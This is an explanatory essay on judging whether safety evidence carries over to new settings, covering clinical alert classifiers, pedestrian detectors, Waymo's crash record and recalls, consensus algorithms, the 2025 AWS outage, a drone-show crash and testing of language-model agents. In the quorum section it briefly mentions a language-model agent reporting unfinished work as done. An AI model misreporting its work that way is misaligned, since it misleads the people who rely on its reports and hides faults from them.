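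When staff do respond to alerts, they change the data that people later use to judge the classifier. In the base-rate example, the classifier correctly flagged 450 of the first hospital's 500 patients with the condition. Suppose those alerts lead to early treatment that prevents the condition in half of the 450. The hospital's records will then contain 275 cases, 225 of them with an alert. Sensitivity appears to have fallen from 90% to 82% and the positive predictive value from 49% to 24%, though the classifier is as accurate as before and its alerts helped prevent 225 cases. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) reports simulations in which this effect distorted observed sensitivity by about 40% and positive predictive value by about 65%.

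Alerts can also make a classifier look better than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics, so an alert that prompts staff to do both can make itself more likely to be counted as correct. They think this effect was limited, because staff had already been receiving alerts from the old version and recorded sepsis rates didn't change after the new one arrived.

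A classifier's predictions may also depend on orders that staff place because they already suspect the condition. The original Epic model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before patients with sepsis had received treatment or tests, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). For the second version, Wong and colleagues found that AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when they counted predictions made before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. But Dutta and colleagues found a fall from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only predictions from before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors often use when they suspect sepsis.

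A classifier can do harm even as its measured accuracy improves. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy only to the patients a model predicts will live longest. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they lose the treatment. But those tumours respond best to radiotherapy, so these patients die sooner than before, and the model becomes better at separating them from patients with slower-growing tumours.

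An operating record is therefore hard to interpret unless the assessor knows whether staff saw the alerts. Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by running their model with its scores hidden from clinicians. Once a hospital relies on a classifier, it can get similar evidence by withholding alerts for randomly chosen patients, but Ansari and colleagues warn that this could put those patients at risk.

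## Vision models: from errors in single images to accidents

An assessor can judge a sepsis alert one patient at a time, but a car's pedestrian detector produces a new output for every frame (still image) of the camera's video, perhaps 50 while one person crosses the road. Developers usually report the proportion of frames or objects the detector gets right, but a safety claim is about how often the car hits someone. That proportion alone can't be converted into an accident rate.

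### Frame errors and accident rates

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames, and ten misses in a row cause a collision. If the misses were independent, the probability of missing a pedestrian in ten given frames would be 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, so low that no fleet would drive far enough to expect such a collision.

Now suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 is someone the detector always misses, such as a person pushing a bicycle hung with shopping bags, and that it misses everyone else in 0.9% of frames. The average is still about 1%, but the car will hit one in 1,000 pedestrians who cross in front of it. A test that measured only the share of frames missed would give both detectors the same score.

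Misses of ordinary pedestrians also tend to come in runs, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. With a frame error rate of 1%, if half of all misses are followed by another miss, the probability of ten in a row is 0.01 × 0.5⁹, or about 1 in 50,000. If nine-tenths are, with the same error rate, the probability is 0.01 × 0.9⁹, or about 1 in 260.

The number of different pedestrians in a test therefore matters more than the number of frames. A test with 100,000 frames of 200 people checks only 200 times whether the detector recognises a person at all. There is an 82% chance that none of the 200 would be of the kind it always misses. Testers would need about 3,000 people for a 95% chance of including at least one such person.

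An average miss rate also gives every pedestrian the same weight. Suppose 5% of the people in a test are in the car's path and the rest are on the pavement. A detector that misses 10.5% of the people in the path and 0.5% of the others has an average miss rate of 1%. Developers can avoid this problem by reporting a separate miss rate for the people the car could hit.

The car's response changes the next image too. At 50 km/h and 10 frames a second, a car has about 29 frames before it reaches a person 40 metres away. If it slows to 25 km/h after one uncertain detection, it has about 58, which gives the detector more chances to recognise the person. But if a false detection makes the car swerve, the camera may then view the road from an angle that is rare in the training images, where errors are more likely. A recording can't show either effect, because its next frame is the same whatever the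 detector does.

### Held-out, corrupted and rare images

Developers normally keep some labelled images out of training and test the detector on them. The result estimates the error rate for images gathered in the same way, provided that the developers put all the frames from each journey in either the training set or the test set. If they split the frames at random, the test set contains near-copies of training images and the estimated error rate is too low. A new city can bring any of the distribution shifts that affect a sepsis classifier, so an assessor needs labelled images from that city.

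Testers simulate bad conditions by adding fog, blur or noise to ordinary images at increasing strength, then plot accuracy against strength. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, suggest using such a curve on the road. A moisture sensor would estimate the fog, and the system would lower the expected accuracy of its road-sign classifier to match. This works only if the added fog resembles real fog. A filter that whitens the whole image equally is a poor imitation, since real fog hides distant people more than near ones.

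Collections of rare images can show how well a detector handles a particular group. If the detector recognizes all 400 different wheelchair users in a collection in time, the zero-failure limit for wheelchair users is 0.75%. This result doesn't establish how many wheelchair users the car will meet, or cover groups whose images nobody thought to collect.

### Local robustness proofs

A local robustness proof shows that small changes to one image can't change the model's answer. Let x be an image whose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and let f(x) be the model's answer. The perturbation set contains every image x′ in which no pixel differs from the same pixel in x by more than a limit ε. The model is locally robust at x if

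f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in the perturbation set.

For a very simple model, the proof takes one line. Suppose the model multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results, and reports a pedestrian if the total is above zero. The absolute values of the weights sum to 100, and the total for this image is 0.6. Changing every pixel by at most ε changes the total by at most 100ε, so the answer can't change if ε is below 0.006. Cameras commonly store brightness in 256 levels, so if brightness runs from 0 to 1, the proof covers a change of one level in every pixel, but not two.

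Neural networks are harder to verify. A program can calculate the range of values that each unit in the network might take, layer by layer, but the ranges tend to become too wide because the calculation treats related values as if they varied separately. For example, a − a is always 0, but if a lies between −1 and 1, subtracting the ranges gives anything from −2 to 2. As a result, the program may fail to prove a property that is true. Exact methods avoid this by splitting the problem into cases, but the number of cases can double with each additional unit, so a large network can take too long to check.

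Most of what goes wrong on a road involves images outside the perturbation set. Moving the image sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel at the edge of a coat white, a change of 255 levels. A sticker changes a few pixels by a large amount. A different pose, a wet lens and a different person all produce images far from x. The proof also guarantees only that the model's answer stays the same across the set, so if the model missed the pedestrian in x, it will miss that pedestrian in every image in the set.

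If a team proves robustness for 95% of 10,000 held-out images, it has good evidence that small pixel changes won't alter the model's output on most similar images, but no evidence about how often the model will miss an object in ten images in a row. Retraining changes the weights, so the team has to run every proof again, though it can reuse the proving software and the images.

### Simulation, test tracks and road miles

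In a simulation, the car's actions can change the next view. Testers can run thousands of dangerous crossings and vary the speed, light and timing. If 10,000 simulated crossings produce no collision, the upper limit on the collision rate is 0.03% for that mix of simulated crossings. Some simulators give the driving software a perfect list of nearby objects instead of images, so their results provide no evidence about vision.

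To apply a simulated result to the road, testers need to show that the model makes the same mistakes in simulation as in real scenes. They can rebuild recorded scenes in the simulator and compare the results scene by scene. Suppose the detector misses the pedestrian in 10 of 1,000 real scenes and in 10 of the 1,000 simulated copies, but misses both versions of only 2 scenes. The error rates match, but the simulator isn't reproducing most of what causes the real misses. A simulator that closely matches real scenes in one city may also fail to match them in another with different buildings, clothing or light, so testers have to repeat the comparison with local scenes.

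Tests on a closed course use the real camera, computer and brakes, so they can confirm that the car stops in time on wet tarmac, which a simulator might predict wrongly. But the pedestrians are dummies of only a few designs. Three hundred runs with three dummies are good evidence about braking, but they are weak evidence about how well the car recognises people, because real pedestrians vary far more than the dummies do.

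Road miles test the whole system together, around real people who behave in unplanned ways. They can support an estimate of the accident rate for a particular version of the software on the roads it has driven. If the car also uses other sensors, the miles can't support a claim about the camera alone, and miles with a safety driver are evidence about the car and driver together.

### The AMLAS argument and what survives retraining

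None of these kinds of evidence is enough alone, so developers need an argument that connects them. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York, is a six-stage method for building a safety case for a learned component. It starts from the safety requirements of the whole system, such as "the car must not hit a pedestrian who crosses at walking pace."

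If the developers retrain the model, the old safety case may no longer be valid. Picardi and colleagues explain that even a small change in the training data can have unpredictable effects, so current practice is to repeat all six stages. They propose transfer assurance, in which developers keep the parts of the argument that the change doesn't affect. Here is how that might work for a pedestrian detector retrained with images from a new city:

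| AMLAS stage | What developers must show | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | What the detector does in the car, and where the car drives | The detector's role stands; the description of the environment needs revision |
| Requirements | That measurable targets, such as no run of ten misses within 40 metres, would keep people safe | Stands if speeds and braking are the same |
| Data management | That the images are relevant, varied and correctly labelled | Old labels stand; new images and the overall mix need checking |
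| Model learning | That the training method and design suit the task | Needs review for every part that changed |
| Verification | That the trained model meets its targets on separate data | Must be repeated |
| Deployment | That the model works inside the car | Tests in the car must be repeated |

The method has three steps. First, while building the initial version, developers go through the safety case, list the conditions that would invalidate it, and create a monitor for each. Second, when a monitor raises an alarm or someone wants to change the model, people assess which parts of the safety case are affected. They may decide to restrict where the car operates instead of retraining. Third, if they retrain, they repeat only the affected stages and update the monitors.

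In one of the paper's examples, an object classifier has an accuracy of 0.87, and the safety case assumes that the system encounters the relevant object once every 10 hours. That implies about 1.3 errors per 100 hours. If the object appears once an hour in a new city, the same classifier makes about 13 errors per 100 hours. A monitor that counts these objects could detect the change without knowing which classifications were correct.

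Another monitor would check that detected pedestrians move plausibly, because a real person can't vanish between frames. It could detect when the vision model loses someone for half a second, but not when the model never detects the person at all, which was the dangerous case in the worked example.

Developers can freeze most layers of a network and retrain the rest. Picardi and colleagues suggest that the frozen layers may not need new assurance, which is the most attractive way to reduce assurance work but also the least certain. The car acts on the output of the whole network, and retraining some layers can change that output even for the old images. Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that no strategy exists yet for assuring part of a model that developers train in increments. Their paper also gives no guidance on when to collect more data and when to restrict the system's use.

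Standards for road vehicles deal with some of the same problems. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns harm that occurs even though nothing has broken. It calls for developers to reduce both known and unknown dangerous situations. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) explain in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that safety engineers traditionally assumed that a system working as intended was safe. ISO/PAS 8800 applies ISO 21448 and other vehicle safety standards to AI components.

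An older standard, ISO 26262, lets a supplier assess a part without knowing which vehicle will use it, so in principle a supplier could assess a detector once and sell it to several carmakers. McDermid and colleagues consider this difficult in practice, because the supplier has to analyse every way someone might use the part. In their experience with an electric motor, that was more complex than analysing one actual design.

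### Waymo's expansion to new cities

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, publishes more road data than its competitors. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo gives these figures for crashes in which anyone reported an injury, whoever was at fault:

| | Million miles | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
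|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

Atlanta offers a rough test of transfer. An earlier edition from Waymo, covering the other four cities to December 2025, left Atlanta out because the cars had driven too few miles there. Those four cities had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, there would be about 6 over Atlanta's 8.6 million miles, and Atlanta's reported rate implies about 7. With so few crashes, Atlanta's true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.7 per million miles, but even 1.7 is far below the human benchmark.

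Waymo's crash rate varied less between cities than its advantage over human drivers did. Its highest rate was less than twice its lowest, while the highest human benchmark was more than three times the lowest. Some of the variation in the benchmarks may come from differences in how often people report crashes. Waymo uses a national estimate to adjust the injury benchmark for unreported crashes and acknowledges that reporting may differ from place to place.

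There is less evidence on serious injuries. Waymo reports none in Austin or Atlanta. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the rate is 0.14 per million miles in Austin, slightly below the human benchmark of 0.17, and 0.35 in Atlanta, above the benchmark of 0.22. Atlanta's data alone therefore can't show that Waymo's cars cause fewer serious injuries there than people do, and any such claim depends on data from the other cities.

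The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, independently analysed crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. For all crashes that a person would probably report to the police, the reduction was 68% overall but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had just started, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, but the sample was small. IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo, because Waymo's competitors don't publish their mileage.

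The earlier miles were a much poorer guide to particular situations. In April 2026 an empty Waymo taxi in San Antonio drove into floodwater and was swept into a creek, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). Another had needed rescue from high water in the city about two weeks earlier. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, explains that the car swept into the creek had detected the water, slowed down and kept going, so perfect flood detection would not have prevented the accident. The recall covers systems dating back to March 2022, so the weakness may have been present during most of the miles in Waymo's record. As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars away from fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was high.

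Waymo's cars had a feature that made them move on if they were blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then wrongly calculated that they were blocking it, and drove past while its lights were flashing. The feature had not changed, but the predictions it received had, so evidence about how it behaved before August no longer applied. This is also a problem for transfer assurance, because an unchanged part can need new evidence when its inputs change.

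Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools recorded six, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. When Waymo issued the recall, it reported no collisions from the fault, so a crash rate would not have revealed the problem. Waymo finished installing a fix in November 2025. A year later, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after the fix. Waymo said it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026.

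Waymo's cars had trouble on new kinds of road even in cities the company knew well. Waymo added freeway driving in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in 2025. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that its cars entered these zones 13 times in Phoenix and the San Francisco area in April and May 2026. Waymo's human benchmarks exclude freeways, so its published comparison with human drivers never supported a claim about freeway driving. In November, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company then stopped using freeways nationwide.

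On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned closed freeway lanes. The other followed a collision involving a car that had obeyed a police officer directing traffic before something briefly hid the officer from view. A test that scored each image separately could not have revealed this fault, because the car needed to act on an instruction from earlier frames.

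Waymo supplements its earlier miles with new testing when it enters a city. In July 2026 it said its driverless rides in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver would at first be only for employees. It was also testing its software in a new model of car with a specialist on board. Dallas and Houston opened to everyone in August, but the published safety analysis doesn't yet include them. A regulator in Dallas could reasonably expect an injury-crash rate on ordinary streets similar to the rates in the other five areas, and a Bayesian calculation can give the miles driven there partial weight. The regulator would still need separate evidence of how the cars handle floods, school buses, road works and police directions, preferably from the software version now in use.

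## Distributed coordination algorithms: proofs under a stated fault model

A warehouse could let one computer decide which robot crosses a junction first, but every robot would have to stop whenever that computer broke down. Owners can avoid this by running several copies of the program, called replicas, on separate machines. The replicas then have to agree, because if one gives the junction to robot A and another gives it to robot B, the robots may collide.

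Agreement is hard because a replica that gets no reply from another can't distinguish a crash from a slow machine or a network delay. Waiting for the reply could block the replica forever, but going ahead without it could lead the two replicas to different decisions.

A proof about a distributed coordination algorithm starts from a fault model, which lists the ways that machines and networks may go wrong. In a crash model, a machine either follows its program or stops. In a Byzantine model, a faulty machine may do anything, including send different answers to different machines. The fault model has to be checked against the target system.

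### Agreement and progress

Agreement means that no two replicas ever commit (treat as final) different values. Progress means that the replicas eventually commit something. Computer scientists call agreement a safety property and progress a liveness property, but "safety" is narrower here than in a safety case, because replicas that never commit anything still satisfy agreement. A failure to commit would only cost money if the robots wait at the junction, but it could be fatal for two aircraft on converging courses.

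Engineers can refute a claim that replicas agree by finding two conflicting decisions in a log, but no log is enough to refute a claim that the replicas will "eventually" decide, because a decision that hasn't come after an hour might still come. To be testable, a claim about progress therefore needs a deadline, such as two seconds, and whether the replicas meet it depends on the target system's network.

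### The impossibility result

*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves that no algorithm can guarantee both agreement and progress under the following conditions. The machines must choose between 0 and 1, with both outcomes possible, and they follow fixed rules without random choices. The network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, but after any delay and in any order. The machines have no clocks. At most one machine stops, and the others can't detect that it has stopped.

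A situation is bivalent if both outcomes are still possible. The proof first shows that at least one starting situation is bivalent. Suppose instead that the starting values always fixed the outcome. If those values were changed one machine at a time, at some point changing a single machine's value would switch the outcome from 0 to 1. But if that machine stopped before sending anything, the others would have no information about its value, so they would decide the same way in both cases. This contradicts the assumption that the starting values fixed the outcome.

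The proof then shows that, from any bivalent situation, some order of events delivers the next message due and leaves the situation bivalent. Repeating this step gives an endless sequence in which every machine keeps working and every message arrives, but no machine decides. The algorithm gets stuck even though no machine crashes, because it has to allow for a crash.

The theorem doesn't rule out algorithms that always preserve agreement, and it doesn't show that endless delay is likely. Fischer and his co-authors say that such problems may still be solvable in practice, under more realistic timing assumptions or with a weaker requirement, such as reaching a decision with probability 1. They also show that an algorithm can always reach a decision under a slightly different fault model, in which some machines may be dead from the start but none stops later, provided that a majority are working.

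Paxos and Raft, two widely used algorithms, preserve agreement however long messages take, and rely on timing only to make progress. Suppose a database in one building uses Raft, and its replicas replace their leader, the replica that proposes values, if they don't hear from it for one second. If the owner spread the replicas between Earth and Mars, where a signal takes at least three minutes to arrive, they might keep replacing leaders that were working properly and never commit anything, but they still wouldn't commit conflicting values. The proof of agreement would transfer to the new network, but years of quick decisions in the building would not be evidence that the database would make progress there.

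### Quorums

Suppose there are five replicas, A to E. Each votes once per round, and a value is committed once a quorum of three has voted for it. If A, B and C vote for X, Y can't be committed in that round, because any three replicas include at least one that has already voted for X. A full algorithm has further rules that stop later rounds from reversing a committed value. If two replicas crash, the other three can still commit a value.

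Now suppose C sends a vote for X to A and B but a vote for Y to D and E. A and B each count three votes for X, D and E each count three for Y, and the two groups commit different values.

With n replicas and quorums of size q, any two quorums share at least 2q − n members. To tolerate f faulty replicas that may send false messages, any two quorums must share at least one correct replica, so 2q − n ≥ f + 1. Faulty replicas may also fail to vote, so the correct replicas must be able to form a quorum by themselves, which requires q ≤ n − f. Together, these conditions give n ≥ 3f + 1. Tolerating one faulty replica therefore requires four replicas with quorums of three, which share at least two members. If replicas can fail only by crashing, one shared member is enough and n ≥ 2f + 1.

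| Replicas | Quorum | Smallest overlap | Crashes tolerated, if none lie | Liars tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Adding a fifth replica to a group of four while keeping the quorum at three lets the group tolerate a second crash, but it can no longer tolerate even one replica that sends false messages.

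A component can send false information without being malicious. For example, a computer may have corrupted memory, a robot may have a faulty position sensor, or a language-model agent may report unfinished work as done. A replica that crashes and restarts with no record of its vote is just as dangerous, because it can vote for X and then for Y. Replicas therefore need to save their votes to disk before sending them.

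The fault model also determines the value of an operating record. Suppose the five-replica database with quorums of three has made ten million decisions without a conflict, and its replicas have failed 60 times, always by stopping. If the target's machines can only crash, the proof already covers agreement, and the record mainly supports the assumption that failures are crashes. Sixty stops in 60 failures put an upper limit of about 5% on the proportion of other failures, provided that someone would have noticed a replica sending wrong messages. If the target's machines can send wrong messages, none of the ten million decisions tested agreement under that fault. The same software could face this fault if it were moved from a locked data centre to robots owned by several competing companies.

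### Model checking and machine-checked proof

Twenty messages can arrive in more than 10¹⁸ different orders, so ordinary tests cover very few of them. A model checker, the kind of tool NASA researchers used on the Remote Agent, can examine every order that a model allows. Engineers write the design in a language such as TLA+ and include the faults, so that at any point a message may disappear or a replica may stop. The checker starts from the initial state, tries every possible next step, and tests each new state against the required property until it finds no new states. If the property fails, the checker prints the steps that led to the failure.

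The number of states grows so quickly that engineers usually check a small version, perhaps with three replicas and two possible values. The result doesn't strictly cover a system with five replicas, although many design faults appear in small versions.

A machine-checked proof can cover any number of replicas. A person proves an invariant, such as "no replica votes for two values in the same round", and a program checks every step. Researchers can apply this method to both the design and the running code, though it takes a lot of work.

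### Faults in verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems whose code had machine-checked proofs. IronFleet used a version of Paxos, Verdi used Raft, and Chapar, a data store, made the weaker guarantee that anyone who sees an effect can also see its cause. The researchers read the code, tested it with unreliable networks and disks, and found 16 bugs.

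Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network, disk and operating system. Three were in the verification tools and two in specifications. The researchers found none in the protocols, despite searching for more than eight months. The table lists some of the assumptions that turned out to be false.

| System | Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|---|
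| Chapar | The network delivers each message once | A duplicate message made a server put an old value back over a newer one |
| Verdi | Clients' requests contain no line breaks in awkward places | One request could make the server run several commands |
| Verdi | A crash won't interrupt a series of disk operations | The server erased its old saved state before writing the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
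| Verdi | The program has enough memory | Code generated from the verified part crashed when a replica was more than 500,000 requests behind |
| IronFleet | The specification requires the server to carry out each request exactly once | The researchers disabled the protection against duplicates, and the system still passed verification |
| IronFleet's tools | The program that checks the proof runs to the end | If it crashed, the tools reported that any program had passed |

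IronFleet's developers didn't consider the gap in the specification a bug, because they had a different understanding of the property they had proved. Either way, a customer who needed each payment to go through exactly once couldn't have relied on the proof.

These results are good evidence for verification, but they also show its limits. Fonseca and colleagues explain that a verified component can violate a proved property only if its code contains a mistake and a matching mistake in the specification or tools hides it. They sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems, and 12 of the 555 bugs were in the protocols. They warn against comparing bug totals for the verified and unverified systems, because the verified ones were research prototypes with far fewer features and users.

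Anyone who moves a verified system to a new site can therefore keep the protocol proof and concentrate on the shim layer. The researchers' tests, which duplicate and reorder messages, interrupt disk writes and check the verification tools, detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Someone who has only a proof of the design needs to test more. *Finding bugs in raft implementations*, from Antithesis, which sells software testing, points out that programmers still introduce bugs when they turn Raft's formal specification into production code.

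### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and storage. At 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025, programs in its northern Virginia region could no longer connect to its database service, DynamoDB. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to software that maintained DNS records, which translate a service's name into network addresses. A program called the Planner wrote plans listing the addresses to use. Another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect, and it ran as three independent copies so that the service could survive the loss of one.

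The software had a race condition, a fault that appears only when events happen in a certain order:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied the newest.
3. The first Enactor, relying on its earlier check, replaced the new plan for the service's main address with its own much older one.
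4. The second Enactor cleaned up old plans and deleted the one that the first had just applied.

The deletion removed every address for the service and left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to fix them by hand. The first Enactor was slow, and its check was out of date by the time it acted, much as in the Remote Agent's concurrency errors. No Enactor had crashed. Tests of a single Enactor could not have revealed this fault, because it requires two Enactors to occur.

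Engineers restored the DNS records by 2:25 am, but other services depended on DynamoDB. EC2, which rents out virtual servers, keeps a lease on each physical machine and needs the database to renew it. So many leases had expired that attempts to re-establish them timed out, and the retries made the queue longer. AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 am engineers began limiting new work and restarting the machines that managed the leases, and by 5:28 am they had re-established every lease.

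New virtual servers could then start, but a backlog of network settings left some without connections. This made health checks fail on AWS's load balancers, which share traffic among servers, and the checks removed working equipment. Engineers turned off automatic failover at 9:36 am. AWS says the event ended at 2:20 pm, more than 14 hours after it began, although DynamoDB had recovered in under three hours. Years of normal operation had evidently not tested a recovery on this scale, and AWS has promised new tests for restoring the leases.

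AWS had used formal methods on another part of the same service. A discussion thread, *Will there be a lesson learned on AWS 2025 East-1 Outage*, quotes a 2022 Amazon paper that says engineers specified DynamoDB's core replication protocol in TLA+ and repeated the model checking when new features affected it. They had not modelled the DNS software. *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025), a blog post about a talk by AWS's Craig Howard, reports that engineers built a TLA+ model after the outage and found that changes made after the original design had introduced the race condition. Checking the original design would have given a correct result that did not apply to the version running in October 2025.

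Finding the race was fairly easy once people knew where to look. Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, reproduced a simplified version within two weeks, using AWS's published account and assumptions about what it left out. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) built on his model, using ChatGPT for a first translation. Deciding in advance which parts of a large system need a model is harder, and so is updating that model whenever the code changes.

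### Groups of drones

The drones in a light show follow paths that a program calculates beforehand, so they don't vote as replicas do, but they still need consistent information about where the show is and which drone flies which path. On 21 December 2024, Sky Elements launched a 500-drone show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the crew restarted the whole fleet before the show, then removed the two drones whose systems did not all show green. Soon after take-off, drones collided and fell. One hit a seven-year-old boy, who needed open-heart surgery.

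WFTV's *NTSB* (2026), a local television station's account of the final report, explains that someone entered a centre point about 5 metres from the intended one. The software therefore assigned drones to the wrong paths, and several crossed during take-off. The heading was also wrong by about 7 degrees, and the misalignment brought the show about 18 metres closer to the spectators. When the crew adjusted the centre, only 498 of the 500 drones received the update.

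A green light on one drone is evidence about that drone's own systems, but not about whether its path crosses another drone's. Checking that all 500 drones had the same data would have caught the missed update but not the wrong centre point, because they could all have had the same wrong value. Likewise, a proof of agreement shows that machines will settle on one value, but not that the value is correct.

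Tests of a small group can also be a poor guide to a large one, because the number of pairs that could collide grows much faster than the number of drones. Ten drones form 45 pairs, and 500 form 124,750. Suppose each pair has a one-in-a-million chance of colliding per show, independently of the others. The chance of at least one collision is then about 1 in 22,000 with ten drones and about 12% with 500. A thousand clean shows with ten drones would put an upper bound of about 0.3% on the chance of a collision per show, or about 1 in 15,000 per pair. At that upper bound, a 500-drone show would average about eight collisions. This calculation exaggerates the risk, since most pairs never come close to each other, but it shows that a clean record with ten drones is weak evidence that 500 would be safe. A single wrong setting can also affect every drone at once, so the pairs may not be independent.

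The group may also lack the fallback that makes one unit safe. A faulty drone can often just land. FOX 35's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* reports that the pilot lost control of 43 drones and let the show continue because he thought intervening could create further hazards. The NTSB's preliminary report says he considered the planned paths of the drones still in the air and the steps needed to pause the show and recover them. Testing that one drone lands safely on command would not have shown whether hundreds could do so together.

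## Generative language models: test results that depend on the whole arrangement

Engineers can prove that the replicas of a database will agree because every replica follows the same rules every time. A language model that answers customers' emails, however, may approve a refund the first time it reads an email and refuse it the next time. Its test results also depend on the software around it, how people score its outputs, and which version the supplier is running.

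### Sampling

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network gives each possible next token a score, and the program that runs the network turns the scores into probabilities. If z(i) is the score of token i, its probability is

p(i) = e^(z(i)/T) / (the sum of e^(z(j)/T) over every token j),

where T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the model has written "Your refund has been" and only three tokens are possible: "approved" with a score of 2, "refused" with 1 and "delayed" with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5, "approved" rises to 87%. The program draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, and each choice affects the scores that follow, so one unlikely token early on can change the rest of the reply.

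At a temperature near zero, the program almost always picks the token with the highest score, which makes the replies more repeatable but no more correct. If "approved" has the highest score for a customer who is owed nothing, that customer will get a refund almost every time. Small changes to the wording of the email can change the scores, so a repeatable answer to one email is weak evidence about a similar one.

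Repeating a scenario adds no evidence when the system is a deterministic controller, but with a language model it adds some evidence, though only about that scenario. If testers run 100 emails 30 times each and see no wrong refund, the upper limit on the failure rate for any one of those emails is about 10%. The upper limit on the proportion of emails that the model always gets wrong is 3%, because they tested only 100 different emails. If they instead ran 3,000 different emails once each and again saw no wrong refund, the upper limit on the overall failure rate would be 0.1%.

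### Tasks without a specification or a reliable judge

The instruction "Answer the customer helpfully" has no list of acceptable replies, and two good replies may have no sentence in common. A program can check the amount of a refund, but deciding whether a reply is misleading takes judgement.

People can judge replies, but they are slow and may disagree. Developers therefore often use a second language model as a grader, which also makes mistakes. Suppose 10 of 10,000 replies are harmful, and the grader catches 8 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag about 108 replies, so the apparent rate of harm is about eleven times the true rate. If people reread the flagged replies and clear the harmless ones, the count falls to 8, which is slightly too low because nobody reread the two that the grader missed. A grader also needs to be tested on the kind of output it will grade.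 Good results on short chat replies don't show that it can find one harmful action in a record of 500 actions.

### Five mismatches with classical testing

Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, reviewed 262 papers on testing agents and related systems. They describe five ways in which agents depart from the assumptions of simple software testing:

| Mismatch | Simple testing assumes | With an agent | Evidence also needs |
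|---|---|---|---|
| Determinacy | Repeating a test gives the same or an equivalent result | The same start can lead to different sequences of actions | A definition of acceptable variation |
| Decomposition | Tests of the parts and their connections support a claim about the whole | Failures often arise between the model, memory, tools and users | Tests of complete runs |
| Specification | Engineers can state requirements as exact properties | Goals such as "escalate appropriately" are partial and depend on context | Limits on what the agent may do, and realistic scenarios |
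| Environment | Testers can fix the operating conditions | Outside services, data and people's responses keep changing | Simulation, adversarial scenarios and monitoring in use |
| Temporal | Correctness shown before release will last | Memory, updates and new ways of working change the behaviour | Fresh evidence throughout the system's life |

Mirto and colleagues point out that engineers who test concurrent software have long dealt with results that vary, and that people who build software-controlled machines already face most of the environment mismatch. But they consider three properties new, or much worse, in agents. Nobody can list all the acceptable sequences of actions. The agent's memory makes its behaviour depend on its history. And its connections to its tools depend on descriptions in ordinary language, which can change without anyone noticing. If a supplier rewords the description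 of a refund tool, for example, the agent may start using the tool differently even though its own code is unchanged.

Many older methods still work within limits. Mirto and colleagues would keep component tests for parts with stable inputs and outputs, contract tests where the agent connects to other software, and hazard analysis of particular tool calls and handovers. Testers can still inject faults, such as a false reply from a tool, and engineers can still control changes to the model and tools. But none of these methods alone can justify a claim about a complete run from results about its parts.

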